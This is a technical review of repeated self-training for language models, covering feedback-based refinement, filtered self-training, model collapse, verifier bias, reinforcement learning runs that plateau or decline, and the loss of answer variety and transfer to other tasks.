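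Chang and colleagues' model is given only the previous line of working, not the original question, so it can't learn to correct an earlier mistake. Each round can therefore improve the answers only by making the individual steps more reliable. By the paper's formula, the share of right answers rises from 52% to 57%, 72%, 93% and 99.7% over four rounds. The gains grow before they shrink, so a small gain in round one doesn't always mean the loop is nearly finished.

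The same theory predicts that the loop won't improve the model if two or more steps start at the level of random guessing, because right answers then contain no useful information about any of those steps. The team tested the predictions on GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini, after resetting their weights and restricting what they could see, with puzzles such as converting a small number to binary. The models roughly followed the predicted curves but improved faster, because they put extra probability on the most common steps in the data. With two steps at chance, GPT-2 improved somewhat but never got close to a perfect score. This confirms that the mechanism works in real networks, but an ordinary coding model can see the whole task, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain.

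Learning can also spread between tasks. The ILF code model trained on 78 tasks and improved on 100 others, so it probably also began to solve some of the training tasks for which it had no refinement. In filtered self-training, those new successes become training data for the next round, but their supply is limited. All four repeated training runs in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) gained less in round two than in round one, and the paper attributes the slowdown on easy tasks to running out of what the base model could reach.

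ILF has a further source of gains, because its refinements can be programs that the model would practically never write. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) describes the advantage of revision in terms of the average number of tries per success, which is 1/Z for first attempts that pass with probability Z and 1/S for revisions that pass with probability S. A task that the model solves 1% of the time takes 100 first attempts on average, but only about five refinements if they pass 19% of the time, which was the refinement model's average in the code experiment. This is the best theoretical argument for repeating ILF in particular, but it holds only while there are still failures that people can explain and the refinement model can repair.

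### How quickly the failures run out

The refinement model in the code experiment repaired 61% of the 128 tasks it worked on. Suppose it did equally well in every round, the model learned to solve every repaired task, and nobody added new tasks.

| Round | Tasks that need feedback | Repaired, and so available for training | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 78 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | about 30 | about 20 |
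| 3 | about 20 | about 12 | about 8 |

Round three would train on about 12 short programs, which is unlikely to change a 6-billion-parameter model much, except by making it memorise them.

Even this estimate is optimistic. A repair rate of 61% in round two seems too high, because the 50 tasks left after round one are those for which all 30 refinements failed. The 128 tasks were also a favourable selection, since many of the messier failures had probably dropped out during annotation. If the repair rate were 30% in round two and 15% in round three, those rounds would yield 15 and 5 programs.

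However, the improved model might make simpler mistakes on the hard tasks, and these would be easier to repair. Any of the 78 repaired tasks that it still failed would also return and add training data, but that would mean round one had worked less well than the table assumes.

The obvious remedy is to use new tasks in each round, as the summary experiment did with new posts. For code, tasks that the model fails become harder to find as it improves. The original model failed completely on about a third of MBPP, so finding 128 failures takes about 390 tasks. If the share of failures fell to a fifth, it would take 640, and someone has to write those tasks and their tests.

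### Retraining with no filter, and with an imperfect one

Without any filter, repeated training on a model's own outputs tends to make it worse, which researchers call model collapse. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, work this out for a very simple language model, which estimates the probability of each possible next token by counting how often it occurs in n examples. In each round, a share a of the examples comes from real text and the rest from the latest model. If n stays the same, the expected squared error R follows

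R_t = R₀ + (1 − 1/n)(1 − a)² R_{t−1}

where R₀ is the error of the first model, which trained only on real text. With no new real text (a = 0) and 1,000 examples per round, the error is about 11 times R₀ after ten rounds and approaches 1,000 times R₀. By that point the model always produces the same token, because every token that happens to be missing from one round's sample disappears for good. If a tenth of the examples are real, the error levels off at about 5.2 times R₀. Real text combined with ever larger samples brings it down to zero.

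A filter can take the place of real data, because its decisions contain information that the model lacks. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a version of this for linear regression, where the task is to estimate the true coefficients θ* of a linear equation from noisy data. A verifier has its own estimate θ_c, which they call its knowledge center. It accepts a data point (x, y) if

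|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where r sets how strict it is and σ_c allows for noise. In each round, the current model generates data, the verifier filters them, and a new model fits what is left. Yi and colleagues show that for a suitable choice of inputs x,

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + noise

where θ_k is the estimate after k rounds and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. What remains shrinks by a constant factor each round, so the model converges to θ_c, the verifier's estimate, whether or not it is the true one. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster but to the same place.

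This loop doesn't finish after one round, even with unlimited data, because a linear model can't reproduce the filtered distribution. Each new model adds noise to its outputs, so the verifier always finds some to reject.

In a made-up example with a single coefficient, the true value is 10, the model starts at 8, and each round halves the model's distance from the verifier's estimate. The table gives the model's error.

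| Verifier's estimate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (unbiased) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 11 (mildly biased) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 15 (strongly biased) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 4.13 | 5.0 |

With an unbiased verifier, the model keeps improving. With a mildly biased one, it improves, overshoots the truth and gets worse again, but still ends up better than it started. A strongly biased verifier leaves it worse than it started. The first round looks like progress in all three cases, so an early gain is weak evidence that the verifier is good enough for a long run. The benefit also depends on where the model starts. If it had started at 9.5, the mildly biased verifier would eventually have doubled its error.

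Yi and colleagues also tested the theory on two kinds of generative model. A small image generator started with 500 handwritten digits and was retrained for 40 rounds on the 10% of its outputs that a separate network rated most realistic. It improved quickly, then levelled off at 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better. The same generator scored 17.6 after training on 60,000 real images. When the rating network was trained on less real data, the generator levelled off early or got worse, as the theory predicts.

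The language experiment is weaker evidence. SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, wrote summaries of news articles and was retrained for 15 rounds on the one-eighth of them that overlapped most with human-written summaries. Its score on this overlap rose and then levelled off, whereas it stayed about the same when the model was retrained without filtering. Almost any theory of diminishing returns predicts this. The experiment doesn't show that the model converged to the knowledge built into the filter, or that a biased filter would eventually have made it worse.

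The knowledge center for ILF is also hard to identify. Unit tests don't distinguish between the programs that pass them, so they give no further direction once a model passes reliably. The people who write the feedback may be a closer match, because their comments point towards a particular solution. If so, ILF would tend towards programs that these people can explain and that pass the tests, including any mistakes that the people and the tests share.

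### The solver–verifier gap

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examines how fast the gains fade. In this setup, a model writes several answers to a question, scores them itself, discards those with low scores and trains on the remaining answer it is most confident in. U_s is the model's average uncertainty about an ordinary answer (the solver), and U_v is its uncertainty about the selected answers (the verifier). Both are measured as the negative log of the probability the model gives to the answer. The gap G = U_s − U_v measures how much better the selected answers are by the model's own estimate.

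Sun and colleagues assume that the gap drives the improvement. In slightly simplified notation,

dU_s/dt = −a k (G − G_∞)  and  dU_v/dt = −c k (G − G_∞)

Here t is training time, a and c are the speeds at which the solver and the verifier improve, k converts the gap into a driving force, and G_∞ is the gap at which progress stops. If the solver improves faster than the verifier (a > c), the gap closes exponentially:

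G(t) = G_∞ + (G₀ − G_∞) e^(−k(a−c)t)

The solver's uncertainty falls along the same kind of curve, for a total drop of a(G₀ − G_∞)/(a − c). Each round therefore brings a fixed fraction of the previous round's gain. If the first two rounds gain 8 and 4 points, the next two should gain 2 and 1, and the total will approach 16. The table of repaired tasks follows the same pattern, with each round yielding 39% as many examples as the one before.

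The team fitted these curves to ten rounds of training on small Phi and Llama models, mainly on maths problems. For Phi-4-mini, the exponential explained over 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% to 45% on competition maths and from 73% to 89% on school maths. In a separate comparison of three versions of a one-billion-parameter model, the version already trained with reinforcement learning improved most slowly, as one would expect if most of its gap had closed.

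The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because many smooth curves that level off look roughly exponential over ten points. Sun and colleagues also fitted uncertainty rather than accuracy, and a model that trains on the answers it is most confident in will become more confident whether or not they are right. They call the approach phenomenological, meaning that its equations describe the pattern without deriving it from how neural networks learn. The theory is useful for extrapolating from early rounds, but it doesn't explain why the gains should stop at a particular level.

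It also applies only loosely to ILF, because ILF's judges are people and unit tests, which don't change as the model trains. The closest equivalent of the gap is the difference between the model's first attempts and the refinements.

One of Sun and colleagues' results is relevant to how feedback should be divided among rounds. They replaced some of the model's picks with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, either all at the start, evenly over the rounds, or all in the eighth round. The theory predicts that the timing makes little difference, and final accuracy varied by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. This fits the summary experiment, where 200 refinements from round one did about as well as 100 from each of two rounds. But feedback in later rounds of ILF depends on the model's latest mistakes, unlike DeepSeek-V3's answers, and that is the main reason to expect it to help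 more than extra feedback at the start.

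## How fast do gains shrink when tests do the filtering?

Chen and colleagues ran ILF on code for only one round, so the best evidence on how quickly gains shrink comes from methods that need no human critics. These methods are easy to repeat because an automatic check, such as unit tests or a known answer, selects the training data.

How fast gains shrink varies widely between experiments. In a 2023 experiment, scores on new coding problems began to fall in the second round. By 2025, some reinforcement learning runs were improving through thousands of small updates before levelling off. The number of training tasks probably explains part of the difference, but how each update is made seems to matter at least as much.

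### ReST-EM on maths and code

Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models, which are now several generations old. They used 7,500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark. In each round, the latest model wrote 32 solutions to every maths problem or 64 programs for every coding problem. The filter checked maths solutions against the known final answer and ran programs on test cases. The team kept at most ten passing solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training set, and fine-tuned the original model on them. Even the smaller problem set has 30 times as many tasks as the 78 used for the ILF code model.

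Scores rose steadily from round to round only on the training problems. On the MATH test problems, most of the improvement came in the first round. The largest model, PaLM 2-L, reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, for a total gain of 6.3 points. On APPS, further rounds lowered scores on both the test problems and HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems that the team used to check whether the gains transferred. These results don't contradict the convergence proof for filtered self-training, which covers only the training tasks.

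Singh and colleagues also checked whether three rounds on MATH were better than one big one. They had the original PaLM 2-L write three times as many solutions per problem and trained on those in a single round. The resulting model scored 40.3%, achieving about three quarters of the gain from three rounds, so taking fresh solutions from an improved model added only about 1.6 points. That difference could be partly due to chance. In another test, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000, which they attributed to random variation between fine-tuning runs. They lacked the resources to repeat the runs and measure that variation.

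Still, this comparison favours repetition more than most of those in the summary experiment do. ReST-EM's first round also improved the model enough to change what it could write. The largest gains were on problems that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so a second round had more correct solutions to choose from.

The decline on APPS is harder to explain. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH. The fault must lie in the later training data rather than in forgetting between rounds, because ReST-EM restarts from the original model each time. By round two, the model writing the programs has already trained on solutions to the same problems, so its new programs may fit those problems closely but be of little use for learning to solve others. Overfitting is a plausible explanation, but it rests on a comparison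 between two problem sets that also differ in subject and in the kind of filter, and the team didn't test whether a larger APPS would have avoided the decline.

Restarting did help with transfer. On PaLM 2-S*, a smaller model adapted for code, restarted and continued fine-tuning did about equally well on APPS, but restarted fine-tuning did substantially better on HumanEval. In LETI, continued training similarly harmed other skills more than the trained one. This is a reason to restart when repeating ILF, even if restarting doesn't raise scores on the target task.

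The other transfer results were mostly good. Training on MATH also raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and additional rounds helped there too. Neither maths nor code training caused a major decline on 23 difficult reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection.

The fine-tuned PaLM 2-L beat the original on pass@k at every k tested, although the gap was usually largest at k = 1. When the most common answer among 64 attempts was taken for each MATH problem, the fine-tuned model scored 48.8% and the original 44.0%. If training had merely made the model repeat one approach to each problem, extra attempts should have helped it much less.

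### A new round at every step

Reinforcement learning takes repetition much further. In its simplest form, called REINFORCE, the model writes n programs y₁ to yₙ for a task x, and its weights θ change in proportion to

(1/n) Σ R(yᵢ) ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ | x)

where R(yᵢ) is the reward for a program and ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that program more likely. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the failures drop out of the sum. What remains is one step of ordinary fine-tuning on the passing programs. REINFORCE with such a reward is therefore filtered self-training with a new round at every step.

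ILF, by contrast, can also use tasks that the model always fails, because it has a refinement model. It trains on a fixed set of programs, while REINFORCE uses new ones at each step. Using new programs makes it harder for the model to memorise particular ones, but hundreds of small weight updates can add up to a large change, and REINFORCE never returns the weights to their starting point.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative, subtracts the average reward of the programs written for the same task from each program's reward. If 4 out of 16 pass, each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, so the model also moves away from its failures. If all 16 pass, they all count as zero and the model learns nothing from them. REINFORCE would still push the model towards whichever programs happened to come up, which adds noise and may gradually narrow what it writes.

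### The rise-and-collapse study

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) reports that this kind of training can quickly undo its own gains. Lin trained 3B and 7B Qwen-2.5 models on competitive programming problems, using REINFORCE and a pass/fail reward. In a diagnostic run with one random seed, the 7B model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The type of task never changed, so Lin attributes the fall to over-optimisation, in which the model settles on a narrow set of brittle habits that earned rewards earlier.

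The main experiment chained ten campaigns of 20 steps, each starting where the previous one ended. Lin tried two remedies. With early stopping, each new campaign started from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that had the highest pass rate in the previous campaign, and could run for three more steps than the previous campaign had needed to reach that peak. The other remedy replaced REINFORCE with GRPO.

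| Model | Training method | Pass@1 after ten campaigns | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| 7B | REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| 7B | GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| 7B | GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |
| 3B | REINFORCE | 4.9% | 2.1–9.5% | 5 |

Each remedy nearly doubled the 7B model's final score, though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few seeds. Early stopping also cut computing time by about half. Combining the two brought no clear benefit. Two of the three combined runs ended at 28.1% and 22.8%, but the third scored around 33% in each of the two campaigns before the last, then dropped to zero.

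The remedies helped the 3B model less: it reached 8.2% with early stopping and 6.8% with GRPO. It reached 9.5% with a more elaborate rule that could shorten each campaign based on how the previous one went. This rule beat plain REINFORCE on four of five seeds, and the 95% interval for the average improvement ran from 0.4 to 8.9 points. On the 7B model, the same rule made no clear difference.

The untrained 7B model scored 25.0% in a separate evaluation. If that figure is comparable with those in the table, none of the four 7B methods beat the untrained model, and the remedies only made the drop in score smaller.

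The collapse may have been less dramatic than it looks. According to Lin's appendix, the pass rate recorded at each step comes from 16 programs for a single randomly chosen problem. A rise from 25% to 81% could therefore mean that 4 programs passed on one problem and 13 passed on a different problem. Lin averages over five steps to show trends, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

Comparing the peak of a campaign with its end makes the problem worse, because the highest of 20 noisy readings will usually be above the last one. Suppose a model never changes and solves half of the problems 10% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Its best reading in 20 steps will almost always be around 40%, while its last will average 25%, a gap of 15 points with no decline in the model. The average gap in Lin's 7B campaigns was 17.6 points with REINFORCE and 16.5 with GRPO. Lin also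 found that most of each decline happened in a single step and called this a cliff, but switching from an easy problem to a hard one would look the same.

Lin tried to confirm the collapse by starting new 20-step campaigns from checkpoints of the diagnostic run. The campaign from step 50 ended at a pass rate of 81%, and the one from step 150 ended at zero. But the supposedly collapsed step-150 model began its campaign at 41%. The average pass rates were 27% for the step-50 campaign and 24% for the step-150 campaign, which suggests a much smaller difference between the two checkpoints.

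The results on held-out problems are also inconsistent. On one set, 7B models averaged 12.3% after five campaigns of plain REINFORCE, well below the untrained model's 25.0%. On another set, models trained the same way averaged 41.5%, above the 34.2% of an untrained 32B model. Until someone repeats the experiment with a large, fixed test set, these results are better evidence that short REINFORCE runs are unstable than that they reliably collapse.

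### Long runs that kept improving

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured progress far more carefully in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 maths problems and held out another 1,000. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times, so each point on their curves is based on 16,000 answers.

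Their longest run used 100,000 hours of GPU time and 7,400 steps. The pass rate on held-out problems kept rising and levelled off near 64.5%, with no collapse. The team describes such runs with the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here C is the computing time used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing time at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The team estimated B at about 2 in medium-sized runs of its preferred method, ScaleRL. At that value, the gains shrink as follows.

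| Computing time | Share of the eventual gain | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 × C_mid | 80% | 30 points |
| 4 × C_mid | 94% | 14 points |
| 8 × C_mid | 98% | 4 points |

Each row takes twice as much training as the one before, so the gain from extra training falls very quickly past the midpoint. The solver–verifier theory also predicts shrinking gains, but along an exponential curve.

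The S-shaped curve, fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the long run, closely predicted the next 50,000. However, the forecast depends on the kind of curve used. A power law fitted to the same data implied that the model would eventually solve every problem. The team preferred the S-shaped curve because its predictions were more stable and accurate, not because a theory of learning required it.

The ceiling also depends on the model and the training method, not just on the problems and tests. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised it. A run that levels off may therefore have reached the limit of its training method, even though the model could still learn much more from the same tasks.

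In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) achieved long-lasting gains with a much smaller model. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write long chains of reasoning and trained it on 136,000 tasks in maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. For code, the reward was the fraction of tests passed. After about 16,000 GPU hours, average pass@1 had risen by 14.7 points on maths and 13.9 on code. The gain on logic puzzles was 54.8 points, but some of that came from learning to put answers inside the right tags, much like LETI's early gains.

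When the team simply extended the first stage of training, scores on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply. To fix this, the team cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates and replaced the reference model for the KL penalty (the penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model) with a recent copy of the trained model. This reset is almost the reverse of restarted fine-tuning, because it lets the weights move further from the original model. Scores then started rising again under the same settings. When they later levelled off, the team doubled the number of attempts per problem and did two more resets, after which scores rose further.

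The run shows that a decline can be temporary, but not what would have happened if the team hadn't intervened. The team decided when to intervene by watching validation scores, and the validation set included parts of the benchmarks on which they later reported results. The final scores are therefore probably slightly inflated, though this is unlikely to account for gains of 14 points.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether early progress predicts later progress. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, on either 48,000 maths problems or the same problems plus 5,000 coding tasks. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350. The maths-only run kept improving at roughly its earlier rate, measured against the logarithm of computing time. The mixed run started to level off, including on maths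 benchmarks.

Over the first 200 steps, curves with and without a ceiling were often nearly indistinguishable. Forecasts were reliable for maths but less so for coding and planning, where scores varied more. Steady gains over a few rounds could therefore continue for a long time or soon level off.

Pass@1 can also rise while other measures get worse. In Cheng and colleagues' results, training most often raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1,024 relative to the original model, especially in maths. This differs from the ReST-EM result and resembles what Wu and colleagues called self-improvement reversal in 2024. One exception was BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, where maths training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%.

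### Which runs level off and which decline?

| Training run | Model | Training tasks | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM, code | PaLM 2 | 2,342 | Test scores fell after round one |
| ReST-EM, maths | PaLM 2 | 7,500 | Small gains up to round three |
| REINFORCE, ten campaigns | Qwen-2.5, 7B | 50 per campaign, or about 70,000 in all | Probably declined |
| ScaleRL | 8B model | About 52,000 | Levelled off |
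| Long training with resets | 1.5B model | 136,000 | Declined at times, then improved again |
| GRPO, maths only | Qwen3, 14B | 48,000 | Still improving at the last step |
| GRPO, maths and code | Qwen3, 14B | 53,000 | Began to level off |

The runs with the clearest long-term gains all had tens of thousands of tasks, but they didn't need a constant supply of new ones. A 16,000-hour ScaleRL run went over the same problems about ten times while its score on held-out problems kept improving. The model produced new answers on each pass, so it wasn't training on the same answers each time. Khatri and colleagues also found it helpful to drop any problem once the model had solved it in at least 90% of its attempts, which left fewer tasks but raised the ceiling on the model's score.

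The number of training tasks doesn't fully explain how soon gains shrink. The 14B model plateaued earlier after 5,000 coding problems were added to its training set. The REINFORCE runs are hard to compare with the others because Lin gives 50 training problems per campaign in the main text and about 70,000 problems in total in an appendix. If the smaller number is right, overfitting to a few tasks is an obvious explanation for the decline. With the larger number, the model can't have seen most of the problems even once in 200 steps unless the batches were very large, so the decline must have another cause.

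One possible explanation is noisy updates. ScaleRL's standard batch contained 48 problems with 16 answers each, and Cheng and colleagues used 512 problems per step. Lin recorded the pass rate on one problem per step, and if the update also relied on that problem alone, each step would have adjusted the whole model to suit a single task. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches can also do less visible damage. Their small-batch runs stopped improving on outside benchmarks while scores on held-out problems from the training set's source kept rising.

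Sampling temperature may matter too. In Liu and colleagues' early training, a temperature of 0.6 made the run unstable, apparently because the model's attempts were too similar, while 1.2 gave steady progress. Lin used 0.7. This is only weak evidence, since Liu and colleagues caution that the best setting may depend on the model.

Some training runs stay stable without a KL penalty, but others collapse without one, and adding one doesn't guarantee stability. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source reinforcement learning system, omits the penalty because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. ScaleRL also omits it and stayed stable for 100,000 GPU-hours. But *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented this. Liu and colleagues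 used the same coefficient and still needed resets. Lin tried penalties between 0.01 and 0.05, and the pass rate still fell to 10% or less by the end of every campaign.

Model size doesn't separate the two groups either, since the 1.5B model improved over a long run while the 7B model apparently got worse. A larger model does seem to raise the limit on performance. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a much larger model built from 16 expert networks exceeded the 8B model's final performance using a sixth of the computing time.

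ILF's code experiment used only 78 tasks, far fewer than any of the stable long runs. If having too few tasks turned ReST-EM's gains on APPS into losses, a second round of ILF on the same tasks would be at greater risk of losses, even with restarted fine-tuning. This is another reason to spend a second round's budget on feedback for new tasks.

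## Do outputs become less varied, and do gains carry over to other tasks?

Repeated training on filtered outputs usually makes a model's answers more alike, even if every program it trains on is correct. The gains still often carry over to related tasks. How much the loss of variety matters depends on what kind is lost, because a model can end up writing in only one style and still solve as many problems as before.

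### What variety means, and what pass@k measures

Two correct programs for the same task may differ only in wording, such as variable names and comments, or they may use different algorithms. To add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list, one program might sort the list, while another might search it three times for the smallest positive number left. Variety can also mean the range of tasks a model can solve at all, often called its coverage.

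Variety in wording is the easiest kind to measure. Researchers sample many answers to the same question and calculate the share of short word sequences that are distinct. To measure variety in meaning, they turn each answer into a vector with a network such as Sentence-BERT and measure how far apart the vectors are. When the answers are programs, neither method reliably detects whether they use different algorithms. For example, renaming every variable raises the wording score without changing how the program works.

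Pass@k at large k measures coverage. If a model solves a task with probability p, its pass@k on that task is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k. A model that solves every task half of the time has the same pass@1, but its pass@10 is 99.9%. So pass@1 can rise while pass@10 falls if training makes a model solve some tasks reliably but leaves it almost never solving others.

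Pass@k doesn't measure variety within a task, though, because a model that writes the same correct program every time gets full marks at any k. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for these by hand in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using maths problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On school maths, their untrained model solved 25 such problems at least once, and for 24 of them at least one answer also had correct reasoning. They consider guessing nearly impossible in programming, where a program must pass every test, but that depends on how thorough the tests are.

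Whether a model solves a task within 256 attempts matters for repeated training, because a filter can only keep successful attempts that the model produces. If a model goes from solving a hard task 2% of the time to never solving it, filtered self-training can no longer use that task, although ILF still can. The result over 256 attempts may not matter to someone who wants a single working program.

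### How variety shrinks when every program is correct

Suppose a model already writes only correct programs for some task. In each round, the training set is N programs drawn at random from the current model, and the next model reproduces those N exactly, each with probability 1/N. Let D be the probability that two programs drawn from a model differ.

Two draws from the new model land on the same kept program with probability 1/N, and then they are identical. Otherwise they land on two programs that the old model sampled separately, which differ with the old probability. On average, therefore,

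D_new = (1 − 1/N) D_old

and after t rounds the chance has shrunk by a factor of (1 − 1/N)ᵗ.

| Programs kept per task | Variety left after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% | 90% |

This loss of variety comes from chance alone, since the filter makes no mistakes here. It is like genetic drift in a small population, where a gene can die out without being harmful. In the earlier example with four possible programs, an ideal first round left program A with 75% and program B with 25%, so two draws differed 37.5% of the time. With ten programs kept per round, that would fall to about 22% on average after five more rounds. Eventually only one program would remain, with a one-in-four chance of it being B.

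Some loss of variety is welcome if it removes wrong answers. In that example, two samples from the original model differed 70% of the time, mostly because the model also wrote two kinds of failing program. Researchers should therefore measure variety among correct answers separately.

ILF's code experiment kept one refinement per task, the most extreme case in the table. Taken literally, the derivation implies that the trained model would write only one program for each training task. The model was far from this, at least on new tasks, where its pass@10 was 68% and its pass@1 was 36%. A model that always wrote the same program for a task would have the same score on both.

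Real training reduces variety less than the derivation predicts. Fine-tuning shifts probability towards the kept programs without removing all the others. The network also learns from all its tasks together, so it can apply an approach from one task to another. Restarting fine-tuning from the original model each round restores much of that model's variety, although the training data still come from the latest model. New tasks help because earlier rounds haven't reduced the variety of programs for them. ILF's refinements also add some variety from outside the model.

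### Self-improvement reversal

Wu, Li and Liu (2024) measured several of these effects over repeated rounds in *Progress or Regress?* They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on four sets of problems: CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K (school maths), MATH (competition maths) and MBPP, the source of ILF's programming tasks. Each model first trained on the solutions supplied with the problems. In every later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers to each training question, a check separated right answers from wrong ones, and the same model continued training on the sorted answers.

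The team compared three ways of training. Iterative supervised fine-tuning used only the correct answers, which makes it the closest of the three to ILF. Iterative direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs of answers, raising the probability of the correct one relative to the incorrect one. A mixed scheme alternated between the two.

Pass@1 generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or fell slightly. The gains were large on GSM8K, up to 12.3 points for Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning, but much smaller on MBPP.

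| Pass@1 on MBPP | After initial training | Best round, supervised | Best round, DPO | Best round, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% | 21.4% | 23.6% | 22.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.2% | 44.8% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

For Mistral and Llama 3, the best round of supervised fine-tuning gained 0.6 points, or three of the 500 test tasks. Picking the best of several rounds by test score could produce a gain of that size with no real improvement. DPO did better on all three models, which suggests that the wrong answers were useful for training. These models hadn't specialised in code, and the training set had only 374 tasks, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains elsewhere. Still, a long series of easy improvements on MBPP seems unlikely without written feedback.

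Wu and colleagues use the term "self-improvement reversal" to describe how other measures worsened while pass@1 rose. They studied these measures mainly on Mistral. They first gave the initially trained model up to 64 attempts at each test problem that it had failed and a later model had solved. The initial model solved nearly all of them. They concluded that repeated fine-tuning had taught the model to pick its correct answers more often, but not to solve new kinds of problem.

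For multiple-choice questions this is no evidence, because someone guessing at random among five options would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 64 tries. It is more convincing for maths and code, but even there, a model that goes from succeeding once in 50 attempts to succeeding reliably on the first has improved in a way most users would notice.

Variety fell under all three schemes. The team sampled 50 answers per problem and measured distinct word sequences, the distance between Sentence-BERT vectors and, for maths, the share of distinct equations. All three measures declined over the rounds among both correct and incorrect answers, so fewer mistakes alone don't explain the decline. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than supervised fine-tuning did.

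### Does lost variety damage performance on other tasks?

To see whether the gains carried over, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, which are harder. Over successive rounds, accuracy on algebra fell markedly under supervised fine-tuning and the alternating scheme, but rose under DPO. The team suggests that the loss of variety may limit performance on unfamiliar problems.

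Their own results are evidence against this. DPO also reduced variety, yet it improved accuracy on the new problems. They also trained the much larger Llama 2 70B on GSM8K for five rounds with the alternating scheme, and its answers became less varied while its accuracy on MATH went up. Lost variety is evidently not enough on its own to damage transfer, though it might still do some harm that a larger model or the use of wrong answers can outweigh.

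The amount of training is at least as good an explanation. For Mistral, each round of supervised fine-tuning used ten times the learning rate of a round of DPO and went through its data three times instead of once. The supervised models had probably moved much further from their starting point, so the rule in *RL's Razor* would predict more forgetting. The 70B model was trained with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, and this may have protected it. A proper test would change the variety of the training answers while keeping the amount of training fixed.

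Wu and colleagues add that DPO's improvement on algebra came from easier problems, while performance on harder ones got worse. They base this on the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest levels, divided by accuracy on the easiest. But this ratio can grow even if accuracy on the hardest level doesn't fall. If accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and stayed at 10% on the hardest, the ratio would rise from 75% to 80%.

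Gains transferred better in other experiments. ReST-EM's gains on competition maths carried over to school maths, with no major losses on general reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models, all trained with reinforcement learning on competition maths, with the models they started from. Physics made up at most about 1% of the training data for nearly all the models whose data mix was published. Even so, pass@1 on physics problems rose by about 4.6 points on average when each model could write answers as long as those it had trained with.

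Physics problems need much of the same algebra as maths problems, so this is transfer between similar tasks. A comparable test for ILF would be to train a model on small Python exercises and then test it on longer programs or another language. The code experiment tested the model only on other MBPP tasks.

### What an imperfect filter does to coverage

The variety derivation assumes that every kept program is correct. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when some kept answers are wrong. Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters answered GSM8K problems, judged their own answers and were trained on the accepted ones. The improvement available from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for every model size.

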